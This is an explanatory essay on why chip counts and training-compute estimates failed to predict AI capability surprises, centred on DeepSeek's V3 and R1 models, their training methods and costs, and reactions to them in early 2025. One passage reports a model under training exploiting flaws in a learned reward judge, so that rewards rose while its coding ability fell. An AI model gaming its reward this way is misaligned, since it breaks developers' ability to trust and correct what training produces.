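# Why AI capabilities surprise observers who can count the chips

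## What can outsiders see of AI development, and why did they expect it to predict ability?

Artificial intelligence companies build their models in large data centers full of specialized chips. Outsiders can see much of this hardware because chip makers report their sales and satellites photograph the building sites. For years, investors, officials and independent researchers have used such evidence to estimate which companies and countries will have the most capable AI, and how soon. These estimates have failed several times. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek startled investors in early 2025, and since then models that companies were using internally have caught officials and experts unprepared.

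### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at once. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Companies install these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site it tracks, the New Carlisle campus of Anthropic and Amazon, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Outside analysts have no meter readings, so they infer the power from the cooling equipment they can see, or from the number and type of chips where they know it. They expect about 80% of their estimates to fall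 within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

A training run uses this hardware to produce a model. The model begins as a network of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. The company feeds it text split into tokens (short words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. Further rounds of training follow, but this first stage, called pretraining, is the one observers learned to predict.

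Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a rule of thumb for it: about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six go into making the prediction and the other four into working out the correction. With N parameters and D tokens, then,

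C ≈ 6 × N × D.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text needs about 5.9×10²³ FLOP.

An outsider can estimate a similar figure from the hardware, without seeing the model, using the number of chips, the length of the run and a guess at how busy the chips were. A machine that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second performs 8.64×10¹⁹ in a day, so a thousand such machines running for a hundred days perform 8.64×10²⁴. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP, nearly sixty times as much.

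The chips used to train models can also run finished ones, which is called inference. A data center looks much the same from above whichever it is doing. Generating each token of an answer takes only about 2 FLOP per parameter, and one copy of a model may need no more than a few dozen chips, but serving millions of users takes many more. Training and inference therefore compete for hardware within a single company. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing at $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference.

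### Scaling laws

The belief that compute predicts ability rests on a set of experiments. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, on varying amounts of web text, and recorded the loss of each. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen: the lower the probability it gave to the tokens that really came next, the higher its loss. They found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute rose, provided that the model's size and its data grew with it:

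L = (k / C)^0.05,

where k is a constant that depends on the details of the text.

Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 5% on average. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is an 11% reduction. The first increase lowers the loss to 2.67 and raises the probability to about 7%, and the second lowers the loss to 2.38 and raises the probability to about 9%.

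That is a modest improvement for ten times the compute, but the regularity of the trends impressed people. Some held across more than seven orders of magnitude, and details such as the depth or width of the network hardly mattered. A company could fit the curve to cheap small runs and predict roughly what loss an expensive run would reach before paying for it. An outsider with an estimate of C could try the same. Loss can't fall forever, since some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also cautions that the slope differs between experimental settings, so a scaling law is a local fit to data rather than a universal theorem.

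It also took researchers only two years to find a better way to use the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using ten times the compute mostly for a bigger model, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule for shrinking the training steps. The earlier team had used the same schedule for all its runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. The new rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

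Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model named Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model from their company, DeepMind. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 percentage points on a large multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects. An observer who knew exactly how much compute each model used would have expected them to perform equally well.

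### Why compute became the gauge

Chinchilla did little to weaken the general belief that compute predicts ability, for decent reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had changed how to split compute between model size and training data, but more compute still meant lower loss. The historical record also supported the belief. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that the compute used for notable AI systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years, and that the first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had a lot of compute or had grants from someone who did.

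Outsiders also focused on compute because it was easier to see than the other ingredients of AI. When Sastry and colleagues compared how easily an outsider can detect each ingredient, they rated compute high, skilled staff medium, and data and algorithms low. The trained model itself also rated low, since it is a file that anyone with access can copy. Because compute correlated with ability and could be counted, they proposed that governments use public information about it to estimate what different companies and countries could build. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, already required companies to report large computing clusters and used thresholds of training compute to pick out training runs for extra scrutiny.

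The same paper warned that training compute is only a rough proxy, and that scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict whether a model can do a particular task. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Critics say this is partly an effect of scoring. A model that gets steadily closer to the right answer in arithmetic scores zero until it gets the answer exactly right. Others reply that exact answers are what count in real use, and that nobody has found a reliable way to identify in advance the smoother measure that would have given warning. This lack of warning seems more important for someone trying to prepare, because even with a perfect forecast of loss they would not know what the model will be able to do.

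### Effective compute

Chinchilla and Gopher differed in how well their makers used the compute they had. Analysts handle this by splitting the input into two factors:

E = C × A.

C is physical training compute, measured in FLOP. A is how efficiently the developer uses that compute, relative to the methods of a reference date, when A is set to 1. E is effective compute, the amount that a developer still using the old methods would need to get an equally good model. Epoch AI calls growth in A algorithmic progress, which covers better network designs, better training procedures and, in wider definitions, better data. A compute multiplier is the factor by which a single improvement reduces the compute needed to reach the same ability.

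An observer who has counted the chips perfectly and knows that a company used 10²⁵ FLOP can still misjudge E. If the observer believes that the company's methods are 3 times as efficient as those of the reference date, but they are actually 30 times as efficient, the observer will estimate E at 3×10²⁵ when it is 3×10²⁶. This tenfold error in A causes the same error in E as missing nine of every ten chips would. Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

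The formula is a simplification. An improvement may help a lot in a large run and hardly at all in a small one, or help with mathematics more than with prose, so a single number for A is always a kind of average. No one can measure A directly. Analysts estimate it afterwards by comparing models whose compute and ability they know, and their estimates of how fast it grows vary widely.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, also account for money. A dollar buys more operations as chips improve, and the same number of operations produces better performance as methods improve. Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more actors can reach it. The researchers call this the access effect. Anyone who keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect.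 In their example, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

### Measuring ability

Checking any of this requires a measure of ability that doesn't depend on compute. Single tests, or benchmarks, work poorly over long periods because models soon score near 100% on them. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score, giving a model more credit for doing well on harder ones. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the calculation assumes nothing about a model's compute or release date. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that one number can't capture everything. They found that Claude models did better than their overall scores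 implied on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model. Epoch AI gives them ability scores of 147 and 146 on its ECI, with error ranges that largely overlap. It estimates that Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much training compute, 5×10²⁶ FLOP compared with 4.8×10²⁴. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and it may be well off, but if it were ten times too high, the gap would still be about tenfold.

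### Four ways to be surprised

A capability surprise is an ability that appears earlier, costs less or is held by different people than those responsible for preparing for it expected. The phrase comes from military planning, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, has used it. Whether something counts as a surprise depends on whose expectations are considered. An event that a researcher predicted in a blog post years earlier can still surprise ministry officials who never read the post.

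An official might forecast that within two years one of the three American companies with the most chips will spend a billion dollars to train a model that can find serious flaws in well-defended software. The forecast could be wrong about the developer, the date, the cost or the model's ability, more or less independently.

The forecast may be wrong about the level of ability, if the model exploits the flaws as well as finding them; about the date, if the model arrives in nine months; or about the cost, if training takes fifty million dollars. GPT-3 is a mild example of falling cost. Training it took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that price, more organizations could afford to train a model of the same ability.

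Finally, the official may be wrong about who will have the ability. A company the official wasn't watching may train the model. Or a developer may publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, which gives the ability to everyone with enough hardware to run it. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. An official who had planned only for the companies with the largest data centers would have had about four months to widen the plan.

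A chip count is relevant to all four parts of such a forecast, but it doesn't show what companies use their chips for, how they train their models, or which models they have built but not released.

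## What did DeepSeek build, and what did the $5.6 million pay for?

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, releases open-weight models and describes how it trained them in more detail than most of its American rivals do. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and a month later DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training V3 further in reasoning. The $5.6 million is DeepSeek's own figure for training V3, published in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The report gives enough detail to see how the company calculated the figure and to estimate V3's training compute.

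DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 chips DeepSeek's rivals used, but the links between chips in the same machine carry 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* by Zhao, Deng and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open-weight model of 2024, on about eight times as many chips as DeepSeek used, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

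### How V3 got more out of its chips

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and in an ordinary, or dense, model every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the largest block of parameters with 257 smaller networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. The model scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

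This works well only if tokens are spread fairly evenly across the experts. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold those experts fall behind while the rest wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the adjustment for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The adjustment affects where tokens go but not how much each chosen expert contributes to the result.

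Zhao and colleagues calculated that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for a dense Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 needed about a tenth of Llama's compute per token and did better in DeepSeek's tests. But V3 and Llama also differed in training data and many design details, so mixture of experts cannot be credited with a compute multiplier of ten.

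DeepSeek's second method saves memory when the model is generating text. To produce a new token, a model looks back at all the earlier ones. For each earlier token it stores a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. V3 does this with 128 parallel mechanisms in each layer, and each has a key and a value of 128 numbers. Storing everything would take 32,768 numbers per token per layer. V3 stores a compressed list of 512 numbers instead, from which it can rebuild the keys and values, plus 64 numbers that carry the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, that comes to

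(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 ≈ 70,000 bytes per token.

V3 compresses the keys and values it stores for each token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 7 gigabytes of memory. Llama 3.1 405B, whose attention heads share some of their keys and values, needs 516,000 bytes per token, or about 52 gigabytes for the same conversation. The same hardware can therefore serve more users of V3 at once. The compression does little to reduce the cost of pretraining, when the model isn't generating text, but it matters more for reasoning training, when the model writes many long answers.

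The engineers also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers occupy and in theory doubles the speed of the multiplications. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 values, so when many numbers share one scale, a single very large number can make the small ones round to zero. DeepSeek reduced this error by giving each small group of numbers, such as every 128 intermediate results, its own scale.

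The H800 also keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. So the engineers had the chip move its partial sums to a more precise circuit after every 128 products, and they left the most sensitive calculations in 16 or 32 bits. When they trained two smaller models both ways, the loss with 8-bit arithmetic stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit arithmetic.

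The remaining problem was the slow connections. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly had to travel between machines. These transfers took about as long as the calculations, so chips that waited for every transfer would have been idle about half the time. The engineers wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which splits the work into pieces and moves the data for one piece while the chip calculates another. They also restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling the traffic. Nearly all the transfer time then overlapped with the calculations. Zhao and colleagues found that chips still spent about 2 seconds of each 20-second training step waiting for work to reach them.

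Mixture of experts reduces the number of operations. Low precision and DualPipe let the chips do the same number of operations in less time, which lowers the cost of training but not the training compute. DeepSeek had already used mixture of experts and the compressed keys and values in its previous model, V2, and had described both publicly.

### V3's training compute

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token still works for a mixture of experts, provided that N counts only the parameters a token actually uses:

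C ≈ 6 × (37×10⁹) × (14.8×10¹²) ≈ 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

Someone who put in all 671 billion parameters would get about 6×10²⁵, which is 18 times too high.

Estimating from the hardware gives a similar total. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Zhao and colleagues report that each chip sustained about 385 trillion operations per second, or 39% of its rated 16-bit speed. Multiplying chip-seconds by operations per second gives 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP, as does multiplying their figure of 250 billion operations per token by the number of tokens. The rule of thumb gives a slightly lower total, partly because it omits the computation that relates each token to earlier ones.

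All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. Anyone can count the parameters in the published model, but readers have to trust DeepSeek on the number of tokens and chip-hours. Still, the account would be hard to fake convincingly, because the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the size of the model all have to fit together.

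As far as outsiders can tell, American models of the time used much more compute. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2,448 billion operations per token, would have needed 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP to train on as much text as V3, about ten times V3's total. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, released seven months after V3, is about 150 times V3's total. V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DeepSeek's tests. On the large multiple-choice exam that Chinchilla's developers had used, V3 scored 88.5%, GPT-4o 87.2% and Claude 88.3%. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its model's training compute, so outsiders can't say exactly how much less DeepSeek used to get similar results.

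### The bill

DeepSeek got its cost figure by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are plausible, since 2,048 chips would reach the pretraining total in 54 days. The price of $2 per chip-hour is only a convention. At $1.50 the total cost would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million. DeepSeek refers to the cluster as its own, so the $2 represents some share of the cost of buying and running the cluster.

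The technical report states right after the total that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. In one of those experiments, DeepSeek tested 8-bit arithmetic by training a model about the size of V2 on roughly a trillion tokens, and it needed a 16-bit run for comparison. At the 155 billion operations per token that Zhao and colleagues give for V2, the two runs would have used about 8% as much compute as V3's pretraining. DeepSeek also tested each of its other speed-ups on small models before the main run.

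The $5.6 million does not cover experiments that DeepSeek abandoned. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe a new number format for sending data between chips, which worked well in trials on models with about 7 billion parameters. They gave it up because converting numbers to and from it took too long on the chips they had. By DeepSeek's account, the figure also includes no failed stretches of the main run, because the engineers never had to restart from an earlier version of the model.

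The $5.6 million also leaves out salaries, collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens, and buying the hardware. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the switches and cables for a network of 2,048 chips cost about $9 million, which is more than the $5.6 million even without the chips. (How many chips DeepSeek owned in total is a separate and disputed question.) The last training stage looks especially cheap, at $10,000, partly because DeepSeek taught V3 to reason using answers from an early model of the R1 series, whose training cost isn't in the table.

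Repeating the final run would cost roughly $5.6 million for someone who already had the recipe, the data and access to a suitable cluster. The figure is useful for estimating how many other organizations could afford to do the same once the recipe was public. It isn't comparable to a company's annual budget, such as Anthropic's estimated $4.1 billion for training and research.

### How reasoning training works

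In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and does much better at mathematics and programming as a result. OpenAI didn't publish o1's training method, but DeepSeek developed its own and published it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and a training program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. DeepSeek started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pretrained, and instructed it to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program checked them by comparing mathematical answers with the known solution or running submitted code on test cases. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for using the markers properly,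 but the reasoning itself was not graded.

The program then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where rᵢ is the reward of attempt i. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and ignore the reward for the markers. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training program adjusts the parameters to make every token of the correct attempts more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable. It limits the size of each adjustment, and it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent version of itself.

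If only one attempt in 16 is correct, that attempt scores about +3.9, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs questions the model can already answer some of the time, which is one reason a strong base model matters so much. DeepSeek's researchers likewise credit R1's success partly to abilities already latent in V3-Base.

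Comparing attempts within a group also saves compute. The standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an attempt is going. DeepSeek's method doesn't need this second model. In tests on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than DeepSeek's method with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so the main advantage of DeepSeek's method seems to be that it uses less compute.

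The researchers checked the answers with a simple program instead of training another model to judge them, because a model under training tends to find and exploit flaws in such a judge. This happened when they used a trained judge to reward helpfulness, and the rewards kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems. Simple checks are harder to fool, but they exist only for some subjects. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it had no reliable way to check them.

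### What R1-Zero showed

DeepSeek created R1-Zero by applying this training to V3-Base without first showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each, the model wrote more than five million attempts. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

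The answers also grew much longer, although the training did not reward length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The researchers describe an "aha moment" when the model interrupted its own solution and started again. But some of the sudden improvement late in training came from doubling the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, when both the scores and the length of the answers jumped.

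Readers can also easily read too much into the wording. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the work for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

R1-Zero started from V3-Base, which had already been pretrained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it didn't add them on purpose. R1-Zero therefore shows that a strong pretrained model can become much better at reasoning without a special set of human demonstrations, but not that reasoning can arise from rewards alone.

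The model's training text could have included the test problems, because the 2024 AIME took place before V3's training cutoff in July 2024. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but admits that this filter misses paraphrases. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after the cutoff. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary V3, so most of the improvement is probably real.

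### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was not a good product. It switched between Chinese and English in the middle of its reasoning, its answers were hard to read, and it wasn't much good at ordinary writing. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most began as correct answers from R1-Zero, which V3 and human annotators then tidied up.
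2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language. This made the model slightly worse at some tasks but easier to follow.
3. It had the resulting model answer a large number of questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable answers. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

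The January 2025 paper gave no cost for any of this. In September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with the cost in its supplement. Training R1-Zero took 512 H800 chips about 198 hours, and training R1 took the same chips about 80 hours. Producing the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Like the V3 figure, this total leaves out preparatory work, which here included experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on older chips.

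Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that the $294,000 for R1's reasoning training came on top of the roughly $6 million for its base model, V3. That training added only about 5% to V3's chip-hours, and the AIME score rose from V3's 39.2% to R1's 79.8%.

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
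| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 58.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

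R1 matched o1 in contest mathematics and competitive programming, but was somewhat behind in science and code editing and far behind in factual knowledge. It improved most over V3 on tasks where a program could check the answers. DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. The two companies may have tested under different conditions, so gaps of a percentage point mean little.

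By September 2026, DeepSeek had released V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model that it rated above its own previous flagship (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reported early outside evidence that pointed to strong performance for the price rather than a clear lead in ability.

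## Who was surprised by DeepSeek, and should they have been?

On Monday, January 27, 2025, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion. It was the worst single-day loss on record, according to Fortune's *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (2025). Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, but the company had already published V3 and its $5.6 million figure a month earlier, and R1 a week earlier. Most of the dates below come from *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

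| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 6, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2 and sets off a price war among Chinese AI companies |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview, an early version of its reasoning model |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, with the $5.6 million figure in its technical report |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration |
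| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia falls about 17%; by now DeepSeek's app has overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the US |
| January 28, 2025 | The White House says it is looking into the national security implications |

The models became famous in that last week, though they hadn't changed. The app was free. It also let users read the model's reasoning, while OpenAI's o1 showed only its final answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that this difference was one of the main reasons R1 got so much attention. Anyone could also check R1's price without reading a technical report. DeepSeek charged developers $2.19 per million tokens of output, over 90% less than OpenAI charged for o1, according to *DeepSeek Debrief* (Zhou, Kourabi and Patel, 2025).

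### What investors, officials and developers had expected

Investors were mainly surprised by the low cost. Many had assumed that better AI would always need more and better chips, and that only a few organizations could afford to build the best models. S&P Global counted this assumption among the pillars of the AI investment boom. If a little-known company could match o1 on a small budget, Nvidia might sell fewer chips.

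But cheaper training can also increase demand for chips, because companies can spend the savings on training better models. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar point. It noted that people had gone within a month from worrying that AI progress was stalling to worrying that efficiency was improving too fast, and had treated both as bad for Nvidia. It also reported that rental prices for H100 chips were rising. Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by the time CSIS wrote its report.

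Washington was surprised mostly by who had built the model. On December 9, 2024, about two weeks before V3 appeared, White House AI adviser Ben Buchanan said at an event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024) that modern AI needed money, chips, data and electricity. He wasn't really worried about the first three for the United States, and he called the American position in computing power extraordinarily strong. His remarks show which inputs the administration was relying on, though they weren't a forecast about Chinese models.

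The new administration seemed no better prepared. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) compared its reaction to that of investors. Trump's press secretary accused the Biden administration of failing to act, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* reported that senior officials from both administrations said they were surprised. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough* (2025), Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart said the CIA was surprised too. She gave no source, and since most intelligence work is classified, outsiders can't tell what the agencies knew.

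Zegart says officials in Washington believed the United States had a very large lead. Yet OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan said the company had told officials from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy that it was four to six months ahead of its competition, according to The Washington Times (2025). R1 came out four months after OpenAI first released o1. An official who believed OpenAI, and who counted Chinese companies among its competitors, had little reason to be surprised by the date. After R1, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks gave almost the same estimate of the American lead, three to six months, in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*.

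Developers were divided. In May 2024, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said that the United States led China by two to three years, which he called an eternity. By November, two months before the market fell, he had corrected himself. After DeepSeek released R1-Lite-Preview and Alibaba released a strong new model, he said he was shocked by how much China had closed the gap. RADII's *Underdog Chinese AI DeepSeek Shakes Up the Tech World* reported both statements.

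Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, said in *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025) that the R1 paper "wasn't super surprising". He knew how o1 worked, and had spent months arguing with people who were sure that OpenAI had used some elaborate search technique, when it was basically reinforcement learning. The interview appeared two days before Nvidia's fall. Zegart reports that none of the AI faculty at a Stanford meeting she attended were surprised either, because they had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. However, she heard this a few weeks after the event, when it was easy to claim in hindsight.

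### Who had written about DeepSeek earlier

Better evidence comes from what people published before V3. In the same month that Schmidt claimed a lead of two to three years, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, reported for SemiAnalysis that V2 came fairly close to GPT-4 with a twentieth of its training compute. DeepSeek had given the numbers for V2: 21 billion parameters in use per token and 8.1 trillion tokens, or

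6 × (21×10⁹) × (8.1×10¹²) ≈ 1.0×10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's training compute, so the ratio depends on SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. Patel and Nishball concluded that Chinese companies were now competitive.

A week later, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reviewed V2 in issue 372 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2024). He noted that it beat Meta's Llama 3 70B on a mathematics test, 43.6% to 42.2%, and was much more efficient than other models of its class. He expected "Made in China" to become as normal for AI models as for electric cars and drones.

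More coverage followed in mid-2024, when articles in Bloomberg and the Financial Times praised DeepSeek's models and their low cost, according to Angelo Calvello in Institutional Investor. Calvello also counted more than ten papers that DeepSeek had published before its R1 paper. On November 27, 2024, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published *Deepseek*, a profile that called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch". The profile repeated a guess by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek had publicly acknowledged only 10,000 of the older A100 chips.

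Some US officials had noticed too. The Cipher Brief cites reports that Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot by the fall of 2024.

These people were right about who to watch, and several were right that the models were unusually cheap. But none of them predicted that a Chinese company would match o1 by January, or estimated what it would cost. Patel and Nishball presented their article as devil's advocacy and said at the end that they didn't believe OpenAI was doomed. Clark's review appeared in an issue that also covered soccer-playing robots and a simulated hospital. A busy official who read the issue would have learned that DeepSeek was good, but the other items would have seemed about as important.

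Some people who followed Chinese AI closely also missed DeepSeek. When its founder, Liang Wenfeng, talked about building a cluster of 10,000 chips, his business partners didn't take him seriously. One recalled thinking that only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do it, according to Fortune (2025). INSEAD Knowledge points out that a 2024 ranking of China's top 50 AI companies left out DeepSeek. A former ChinaTalk guest admitted in a comment there that he had been wrong to say, in October 2023, that China would lag for a while.

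### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei published his essay on January 29, two days after the market fell. He argued that V3's cost should have surprised nobody, because it was roughly what the existing trend predicted:

1. The cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year.
2. American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about a year old, so an equally good model should now cost three to four times less.
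3. V3 wasn't equally good. Amodei put it about a factor of two behind on the scaling curve, meaning that a developer using the same methods would need about twice the compute to catch up. A weaker model is cheaper to train at any date, which gives another factor of two.
4. Multiplying these gives 4 × 2 = 8. It would therefore be normal for V3 to cost eight times less than the American models.

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Comparing that with V3's reported cost of $5.6 million, he concluded that DeepSeek was at best on trend and probably behind it.

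The fourfold rate is the least certain part, and Amodei called it a guess. In 2020 his team at OpenAI published an estimate of 1.68 times a year, which covered better algorithms but not hardware. He thought progress had sped up since then. Patel and colleagues also use a fourfold rate, while CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of threefold for algorithms alone.

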